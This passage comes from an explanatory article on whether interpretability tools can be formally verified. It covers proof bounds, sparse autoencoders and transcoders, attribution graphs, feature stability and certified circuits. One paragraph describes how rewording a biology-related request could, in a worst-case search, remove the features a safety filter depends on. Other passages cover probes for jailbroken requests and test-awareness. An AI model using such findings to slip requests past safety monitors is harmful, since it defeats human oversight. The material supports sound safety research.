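Separating attention from copying made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five points. The next step shortened the proof by a further factor of only 16 and lowered the proven accuracy by another 25 points. Some versions that used an even simpler description of the weights proved an accuracy of almost zero.

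The proven accuracy falls because a proof must cover the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out. In the matrix that controls attention, the pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next component. The remaining components look like noise and have little effect in practice, but without a description of them, the proof must cover the case where they always favour the wrong answer. If 100 independent errors of plus or minus 0.01 affect a number, their total is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. When several parts run in sequence, the worst case for one feeds into the next. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error and consider it a key challenge for the approach. It already weakened the bounds for a one-layer network, so it would probably be much worse in a large language model. Researchers can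 also attempt proofs about smaller targets, such as a single circuit or a simpler network that imitates one part of a model.

Proving an accuracy of 95.3% avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, although a random sample of 5,000 inputs would estimate the accuracy to within two percentage points. The proof also tests the explanation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds for proofs of a given length. An alignment map that works as a look-up table can pass a swap test, but it wouldn't shorten a proof much, because the proof would have to check every entry in the table.

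### Properties that nobody can write down

All of these methods need a formal statement of the property being verified. For ACAS Xu, experts had to help write the rules for when an aircraft should turn. Robustness is easier to state because the same definition works for almost any classifier, which is partly why it has received so much attention. But a proof of robustness shows only that small changes to an input don't change the answer. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit can be robust if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered image. The vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

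Gross and colleagues could prove a minimum accuracy because the largest of four numbers has an exact definition. For the model that summarises support tickets, an engineer could define "the summary contains no card number" as a rule about strings of digits. "The summary mentions every deadline" is much harder to define, because the engineer would have to specify every way a customer might express a deadline and every summary that conveys it. They could train a second model to recognise deadlines and use its output as the definition, but then the proof would show only that the second model classifies the summaries as complete.

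## Can a dictionary of features stand in for the model?

An engineer who can't define a deadline as a rule about text could try to define it in terms of the model's activations. If the model that summarises support tickets has a feature for deadlines, a program could send a ticket to a person whenever that feature is active as the model reads it. Researchers look for such features by training a replacement network, which imitates part of a model but has few units active at a time. The result is a kind of dictionary in which each feature has a number, a direction in activation space and a plain-language label, such as "mold growth and health implications". The dictionary would be a useful abstraction layer if its entries were reliable.

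### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. It takes the activation h at one layer and computes

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The function φ sets most of the strengths to zero. In some autoencoders φ is ReLU. In others it is TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths, or JumpReLU, which keeps only those above a threshold that training sets for each feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

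‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (a penalty on active features)

over many activations, so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h but uses few features. TopK autoencoders can do without the penalty, because k already limits the number of active features.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but a penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours using the third direction alone, because 5 is less than 3 + 4.

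Real dictionaries are much larger. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and an autoencoder that OpenAI trained on them has 24,576 features. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that an average of about 74 of these features were active at a time.

A transcoder has the same form, but it imitates an MLP block. It reads the block's input x and is trained to produce the block's output:

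W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ ≈ MLP(x)

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder describes a step of the computation. Researchers can therefore use transcoders to calculate how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer.

### Where the labels come from

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect passages that activate it and have a language model summarise what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes many of these labels. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers labelled features by hand, sometimes starting from an automatic label, because they generally found human labels more reliable. The easiest features to label respond to a particular word or make a particular next word more likely. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and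 harder to label.

A feature's label can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that picked out Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A sensible label is also weak evidence that the model uses the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, but the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. On activations from real models, autoencoders with partly random features scored as well for interpretability as fully trained ones. Ladner and Althoff also cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights get similar scores for their labels.

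### Attribution graphs and error terms

Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders to trace how a model reaches a particular answer. In their cross-layer transcoders, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If fₘ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer m, the imitation of the MLP output at layer n is

ŷₙ = W₁→ₙ f₁ + W₂→ₙ f₂ + … + Wₙ→ₙ fₙ

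They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model.

Replacing all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly difficult, since the test included only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. But errors also compound from layer to layer, as they do in stacked descriptions.

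To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by hand, in effect. At every layer and token position, they add an error term:

e = MLP(x) − ŷ

If an MLP block outputs 5.0 in one coordinate and the transcoder outputs 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The corrected replacement adds this error back and reuses the attention weights and rescaling factors from the model's original run on a prompt, so it gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

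This agreement would hold however inaccurate the transcoder was. Even a replacement that always output zero would match after the correction, because the error terms would contain the MLP blocks' entire output. The corrections also apply to only one prompt. On another prompt, the transcoder might output 4.2 where the model outputs 4.0, and adding the 0.8 correction would increase the error.

The researchers can split the resulting computation into parts. With the attention weights fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens in the prompt and the error terms. Each contribution is the strength of the source times the weight that connects it to the target. An attribution graph shows these contributions. If a feature's total input is 2.0, the graph might show 1.5 from one earlier feature, 0.7 from another and −0.2 from an error term. Even a short prompt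 can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential ones. They can usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explanation.

The graph does not show where an error term comes from, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt and the rest from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, which each imitate a single layer, 37% came from the prompt.

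The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several paths. One computes the last digit, 5, others estimate the size of the answer, and together they give 95. To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues set certain features in the real model to the negative of their normal strength. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, doing it to the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed a separate path for the last digit, but it didn't predict every result.

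Across many such tests, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The researchers also made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. This matters to an engineer who wants to use the graph to plan a repair, because the two networks could differ a good deal after a change even though they agreed exactly before it.

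The method has two built-in omissions. The graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps the model carries out separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all involving features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but would mislead someone who wanted to change the fourth step.

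### Features under paraphrase

An engineer can't inspect a new graph for every ticket, so a dictionary must stay reliable over a declared domain to work as an abstraction layer, or at least stay reliable when a customer rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff tested this on replacement networks for five models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

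They took sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word with several meanings in each. They then reworded the text before that word and recorded the model's activation at the word for each version. The lowest and highest values in each coordinate define a box that contains all these activations. Finally, a search program looked inside the box for the activation that changed the 20 strongest features the most. The measure of change was

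overlap = (features in both lists) / (features in either list)

If two lists of 20 have ten features in common, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The ranges below cover nine sets of replacement networks, four of them transcoders and five autoencoders:

| Level of paraphrase | Change to the earlier words | Overlap in the worst layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | One word becomes a synonym | 0.27 to 0.70 | 0.37 to 0.79 |
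| Medium | All content words become synonyms | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.18 to 0.62 |
| Major | A language model rephrases the text | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.54 |

GPT-2's autoencoder had the lowest overlap at every level. In its worst layer, a minor paraphrase could reduce the overlap to 0.27, leaving only eight or nine of the 20 features. At the other two levels, only about two remained. GPT-2's transcoder had the highest worst-layer overlap at every level, so the result depends heavily on the replacement network as well as the model.

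These figures come from a search for the worst case in the box, which includes combinations of values that no reworded sentence produced, so they don't measure the typical effect of changing a word. One example in the paper uses the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder had labels related to biology. One permitted change was to replace "someone" with "somebody". The search found an activation in the box at which only three of the original eight features remained in the top eight, and none of them were biology features. A safety filter that relied on the biology features would miss the request at that activation. But the activation came from the search, so the example doesn't establish that writing "somebody" would get the request past the filter.

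Some of the changes come from the model rather than the dictionary. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token on 21% of minor paraphrases. If the model computes something different, an accurate description should change too. The 21% can't be subtracted from the loss of overlap, because it comes from real sentences, while the overlap comes from the worst points in the boxes. A model can also keep the same prediction when its activations have changed a great deal.

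High overlap wouldn't prove that a dictionary is accurate. A replacement network that always activated the same 20 harmless features would have a perfect overlap of 1 but be useless to a safety filter.

### Certifying the gap

To measure the dictionary's share of the error, Ladner and Althoff compare it with the model on the same activations. An autoencoder meets their criterion if

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every activation h in the box

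For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and the MLP block's output. The smaller δ is, the more closely the replacement network matches the model throughout the box.

Suppose an MLP block computes 3x for x between 0 and 1, and a transcoder computes 2.5x + 0.2. They agree at x = 0.4, so someone who tested only that input would find no error. The block's output minus the transcoder's is 0.5x − 0.2, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.3, so the smallest valid error bound δ is 0.3.

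The smallest δ is harder to calculate in a real network. Ladner and Althoff join the two computations into a single network that outputs their difference, then use the verifier CORA to prove an upper bound on that difference. A search for activations that make the difference large gives a lower bound, and the smallest valid δ lies between these bounds. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

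For GPT-2's autoencoder, the certified δ at layer 1 was typically below 1, which is about as large as the change in the model's own residual stream when a sentence was paraphrased. The gap and its lower bound both grew in later layers, so the increase isn't just a result of loose calculations. GPT-2's transcoders generally had larger gaps, probably because imitating an MLP block is harder than reconstructing an input. The other models' autoencoders also became less faithful in deeper layers.

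For layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, Ladner and Althoff found that the smallest valid δ for the median sentence was between 0.06 and 0.23 for minor paraphrases, between 0.10 and 0.73 for medium ones, and between 0.19 and 1.94 for major ones. For major paraphrases, nearly all of the autoencoder's 131,072 features were undetermined, meaning the verifier couldn't determine whether the autoencoder would keep or discard them. The bound on the reconstruction was still valid, but it would be little help to someone who wanted to rely on the feature labels.

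### Training for a smaller gap

Standard training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations in the training data, but not of nearby activations. Ladner and Althoff added a term that penalises the size of the set of possible errors in a box. On the layer 6 autoencoder of GPT-2, this verification-aware training reduced the certified bounds by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on unaltered sentences from 74 to 14, but made the reconstructions of those sentences slightly less accurate.

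The remaining gap was large. The median bound was about 50, while the boxes typically extended no more than about 0.7 from their centre in any coordinate. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. For much smaller boxes, extending only 0.01 from the centre, the new training nearly tripled the median bound, from 11 to 30. An engineer would have to choose the box size before deciding which version to use.

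The verifier can also prove that certain features will stay among the strongest 20. It calculates the range of each feature's strength over the box. If a feature never falls below 2.0, and fewer than 20 others can ever reach 2.0, that feature must stay in the top 20. After the new training, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test, so a program that needs a particular feature could rely on the proof for very few of them. More of the 20 may actually stay in the top 20, because the test uses a separate range for each feature.

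Each proof covers one layer and one box. The boxes were built from a sample of paraphrases, so a customer's wording might produce an activation outside the box. Ladner and Althoff propose to cover the whole model by proving that each block's outputs fall inside the next block's box, but at layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes were about five times too small for this. They also point out that a faithful dictionary can be incomplete. If it has no feature for something dangerous, a person reading the active features will never see it.

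### Retraining the dictionary

Training the same autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two different dictionaries, even if the only change is the random seed that sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often an individual feature from one had a match in another. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

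The stable features were more useful. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Removing stable features hurt its predictions much more, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

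A dictionary's stability also depends on its settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on a small Pythia model for each of three values of k, the number of features active at a time. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The stable share of the dictionary was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. All three runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made matches more common.

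Training many dictionaries to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues predicted stability from statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its neighbours. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

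Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually. The individual directions differed from one dictionary to another, but the unstable features in each lay largely in the same subspace, just as north and east span the same flat field as north-east and north-west. The subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, so knowing it narrows down the possibilities only moderately. It also has no label that an engineer could use in a rule.

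Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and trained a new autoencoder from them. The new autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. This could be a good way to build a dictionary for others to use. Without such a step, a rule like "block the request if feature 8753 is active" depends on the seed. If someone retrains the dictionary, feature 8753 may mean something else, and there may be no single feature with its old meaning.

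### Dictionary features and plain classifiers

An engineer who only wants to detect deadlines could do it without a dictionary, by marking which of a few hundred tickets contain one and training a probe, a small classifier, directly on the model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, whose tasks included recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. For the dictionary version, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples and trained the classifier on those alone. They expected this to help when data were scarce or noisy, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

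To keep the comparison fair, the study simulated someone who tries several methods and uses whichever does best on validation data, first without dictionary probes and then with them. With plenty of training data, the dictionary probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding dictionary probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. They gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they did worse than an ordinary linear classifier when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

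One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", found the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A deadline feature with this fault would seem to work on the company's English support tickets but miss deadlines in French ones.

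The dictionary did help Kantamneni and colleagues find mistakes in data. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. By majority vote, three language models judged about a quarter of the labels in a sample to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary classifier. Another feature revealed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end in a full stop. The researchers later found that they could have spotted both problems with an ordinary classifier, although published labels for the features made the search easier.

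The researchers also warn that comparing a dictionary with weak alternatives can make it look better than it is. Dictionary probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they used features from the whole text and ordinary probes used only the last token, but on 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that accurate reconstruction may not be a good guide to usefulness, since newer types of autoencoder reconstruct activations better but weren't significantly better for these tasks.

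### How laboratories use dictionaries

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to a real product. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested the classifiers on jailbreaks and datasets they hadn't used in training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap.

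A linear probe also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained it on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information, so choosing better features from the same dictionary wouldn't fully solve the problem. The team decided to give research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, but still cited promising work that used them to audit models and suggest hypotheses about text datasets. Their own dictionary had helped them notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, which a classifier could have learned instead of harmful intent.

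Later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how the same team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda wanted researchers to judge methods by how well they do on measurable tasks connected to safety. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

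Anthropic's team used attribution graphs in nine case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since reproduced and extended the method, as they describe on Neuronpedia. An open software library, *circuit-tracer*, produces the graphs for other models, including the error terms, and lets users change a feature's strength and see how the model's output changes.

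A dictionary doesn't have to be as accurate for these uses as it does for a safety filter. Someone investigating a strange answer may not know what to train a probe for, and a graph can help them decide where to look. They can then test what they find on the model itself, so a wrong label wastes some of their time but doesn't let a dangerous request through.

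## Can a single circuit be certified?

Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, and proofs about dictionary features cover only a few features at a time. Some researchers therefore try to prove only that the circuit for one behaviour matches the network, or a short program, on every input in a declared domain. With such a proof, an engineer could rely on the circuit to describe that behaviour, but only within that domain.

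### Running the circuit beside the network

Researchers usually test a circuit by patching the activations outside it and running it on some examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the examples with a proof. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, in which both halves receive the same input z. A verifier then tries to prove that

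|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

for every z in the domain, where δ is the largest difference that the researchers accept.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) for x between 0 and 1, and a researcher proposes a circuit that keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero. The circuit matches the network exactly at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but at x = 1 it outputs 2 while the network outputs 2.1. If the tolerance δ is 0.05, the circuit passes the tests at those first three inputs, but a verifier that checks the whole interval would reject it.

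This proof assumes one fixed value for everything outside the circuit. Zero is a common choice, but a component may never output zero when the network runs normally. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define robustness to changes in the patched values. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, and the components outside it take the activations they have when the full network runs on another input, z. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output on x for every z in a chosen region. In the example, the network outputs 0.4 at x = 0.2. The second neuron's patched value ranges from 0 to 0.1, depending on z, so the circuit's output ranges from 0.4 to 0.5. The circuit is robust if δ is 0.1, but not if δ is 0.05.

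### Circuits that pass on samples and fail in between

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four small vision networks. Their program started with the full network, tried removing each component in turn, and kept the removal if the smaller circuit still passed a check. In the sampling version, the check compared outputs on three images. In the certified version, the verifier had to prove that the outputs stayed close for every small change to the pixels of those images. The researchers then ran the verifier on the sampled circuits too:

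| Network | Components | Sampled circuits: size, time | Sampled circuits faithful throughout the region | Certified circuits: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2, 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8, 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6, 991 s |
| Runway images for a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8, 180 s |

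(A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.) All the certified circuits were faithful throughout the region, because the program removed a component only after the verifier had proved that the circuit would stay faithful without it. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits but took thousands of times longer to find.

The sampling version was a weak baseline because it tested only three unaltered images per circuit. A researcher who also tested a few thousand altered images would probably catch many of the failures, although no number of samples would give a proof.

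The certificates are also narrow. Each one covers three images of a single class and their close neighbours, which for CIFAR-10 photographs are versions with no pixel changed by more than 0.015. "Faithful" means that the circuit's score for the correct class stays within 2 points of the network's. The scores for the other classes can differ by more, so a certified circuit could still pick a different class. When the researchers instead required the correct class to stay well ahead of the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits for handwritten digits passed.

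Widening the region makes the circuits larger and so less useful as simplifications. As the permitted change to each pixel of a digit image rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 of the 34 neurons to 28.8. For the runway network, the average circuit kept 7.9 of the eight filters at a permitted change of 0.01.

The patched values also mattered. Of the CIFAR-10 circuits found by setting other filters to zero, 46.4% stayed faithful across a range of realistic values, compared with 33.3% of those found using average values. These percentages exclude the 31% of circuits on which the verifier timed out.

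### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because people can understand them more easily, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues explain the differences with a network of six components that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It combines the components with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The components are

v₁ = x₂

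v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Identical bits cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The network's output is therefore x₂, and a circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example | Checks to find one among 72 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | v₁ to v₆ | About 7 |
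| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to 2,628 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 72, under a condition explained below |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | Up to 2⁷², by trying every circuit |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality can mislead. Removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, and removing v₃ alone does the same, but removing both leaves v₁, which gives the correct output. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that all three were essential. Hadad and colleagues present the circuit v₁ to v₅ as only quasi-minimal, but by their own definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one component changes the output.

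### The cost of finding a circuit

The last column of the table gives the number of checks for a network the size of the CIFAR-10 network. Adolfi and colleagues, who studied the computational complexity of circuit discovery in 2025, proposed quasi-minimality and a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit in very few checks. The search removes half of the candidate components at once, then tries a larger or smaller group depending on the result. Testing the components one by one, and starting again after every round that removes a component, gives a locally minimal circuit but takes up to 72 + 71 + … + 1 checks.

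A single pass of 72 checks is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the XOR network, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if three conditions hold: the circuit is required to be robust to changed inputs and changed patched values simultaneously, the patching region includes the input region, and some single input can produce each mixture of activations from two inputs. A trained network will often fail the last condition, because its components respond to the same input and so their activations vary together.

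Under monotonicity, researchers can also avoid trying all 2⁷² circuits. Suppose that removing component A breaks the network's behaviour, and so does removing B and C together. Every faithful circuit must then contain A and at least one of B and C, so it needs at least two components. If A and B pass the check, they form a smallest possible circuit. In general, a faithful circuit must include at least one component from every such group, so the smallest set that does this gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. Finding that set is an NP-complete problem, though existing solvers often handle it quickly. In some runs on the digit network, the circuit from a single pass matched this bound, so no smaller faithful circuit existed.

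Each check is a verification problem that can take exponentially long, so Hadad and colleagues limited the verifier to 45 seconds per check. The CIFAR-10 search averaged about 41 seconds per filter, so many checks may have timed out. If the verifier can't show in time that a component is safe to remove, the component has to stay in the circuit. The circuit is still provably faithful, but it may contain unnecessary components, and the minimality proofs no longer strictly apply.

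### Circuits that change with the examples

A discovery method finds a circuit from a set of examples, and replacing a few of them with equally good ones can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. Its program deletes each example with probability p, runs any discovery method on the rest, and repeats this many times. It keeps components that appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs, excludes those absent from more than a fraction τ, and leaves the rest undecided.

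If someone later changes r of the examples, the change has no effect on runs that would have deleted all r of them anyway, which happens with probability pʳ. A component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and it keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

With p and τ both at 0.9, changing four examples can lower the share from 0.9 to about 0.56 at worst, and changing five could lower it to 0.49, so the guarantee covers four changes. The program estimates the shares from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

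Leaving out the undecided components also improved the circuits. Anani and colleagues report up to 80% fewer connections in GPT-2 Small at the same or better accuracy, and accuracy gains of up to 56% on unfamiliar kinds of images. But the certificate covers only which components the method selects, so a discovery method that made the same mistake on every subset of the examples would still get a perfect certificate.

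### Four checks on a language model's circuit

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to prove claims about circuits in a language model with the size and layout of GPT-2 Small. The main task was closing a quotation: given a text with an open quotation mark, the circuit must prefer a single or a double mark to match it. A similar task required a square or curly closing bracket. A circuit here is a set of connections between components, with all other connections set to zero. Somani checks four properties:

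- **Equivalence:** on every prompt in the domain, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter get the same choice.
- **Necessity:** for each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which removing it changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** small changes to the final residual stream vector, just before the model scores the next token, don't change the choice.

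All four tests concern the choice between two tokens, so a circuit could pass them even if the model gives a higher probability to a third token that doesn't close the quotation.

In a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani verified all four properties for a quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six, each on 128 possible inputs. GPT-2 was much harder because solvers handle two of its operations badly. Its attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and its normalisation steps divide by a quantity that also does.

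Somani therefore replaced the model's softmax with sparsemax, a function made of linear pieces that sets many attention weights to exactly zero. Somani also used a simpler activation function in the MLP blocks and trained the model further so that all 25 normalisation steps could be removed. The rebuilt model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 7% higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 that Somani had trained in the same way. Removing the normalisation accounted for about one of those seven percentage points.

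### Nearly exact circuits

Somani first looked for circuits in the rebuilt model by removing connections and testing what remained. After each round, the circuit faced new prompts once, and those prompts then joined the pool for the next search:

| Round | Quote circuit on new prompts | Bracket circuit on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| B | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| C | 511 of 512, with 17 connections | 512 of 512, with 340 connections |

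The bracket circuit in round C was exact only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Both tasks require the same method, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so task difficulty can't explain the difference. Somani attributes it to how widely the model spreads each behaviour over its components.

A score of 511 out of 512 isn't enough to support a claim about every prompt, though it would satisfy most users of a sampled test. The quote circuit had been exact in both earlier rounds. Somani then set out to build an exact circuit instead of searching for one, for the quote task only and on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

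### The program that the model ignored

The plan was to replace attention heads in the quote circuit with small programs that select where to attend based on the identity and position of the tokens. A solver can handle such a program easily because its attention pattern is fixed for any given prompt. The model then needs some retraining to work well with the replacements.

Retraining the tiny transformer restored the right answers, but the model had learned to produce them by another route, and removing the program made no difference to its decisions. Somani then trained the model so that removing a program would impair its performance, but a later head began performing the same function. The programs became necessary only after the training penalised every such route, separately and in combination, and a program replaced the new head as well.

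This didn't work at GPT-2's scale. The retrained model answered correctly with or without the programs, so Somani tested the model from before any programs were inserted. He deleted the two attention heads that the programs were meant to replace, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. It already had a backup route, and retraining only extended that route to the remaining 24 prompts.

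Somani froze every parameter outside the programs and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint to prove that none had changed. Training could adjust only the matrices that carry a program's output into the rest of the model. Deleting the programs also removes everything the training changed, so the model behaves exactly as it would have without the training, which means training can't create a new bypass. The model was right on all 1,280 prompts with the programs in place and still right on 1,256 without them.

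One of the two programs was unnecessary. The final circuit connects the token embeddings to the first MLP block, that block to the remaining program, and the program to the choice of quotation mark. Somani verified all four properties in about 67 seconds. Removing any one of these three connections makes the circuit get 640 prompts wrong, which is every prompt of one quote type.

The three-connection circuit for quotes contains a part that Somani built, and nobody has yet tried the same construction on brackets, so it would be unfair to conclude that quotes need three connections and brackets need 144 heads. In the searches without construction, the comparison was between 17 connections with one error and 340 with none.

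The backup route also limits what an engineer can do with the certificate. The proof covers the circuit running alone, but the full model can close most quotations without that circuit. Editing the circuit might therefore have almost no effect on how the model closes quotations.

### A certified radius

Proving equivalence on the 1,280 listed prompts amounts to running the circuit on each one in exact arithmetic, and Somani acknowledges that simple enumeration can do this. Enumeration cannot prove robustness, because there are infinitely many small changes to a vector.

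Let the margin m be the score of the chosen quotation mark minus the score of the other. The model computes each score by multiplying the final vector by a list of weights, u for the chosen mark and u′ for the other. If every entry of the vector can change by up to ε, the worst change pushes each entry in whichever direction favours the other mark. This reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, so the choice is safe as long as ε is smaller than

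radius = m / Σ|uᵢ − u′ᵢ|

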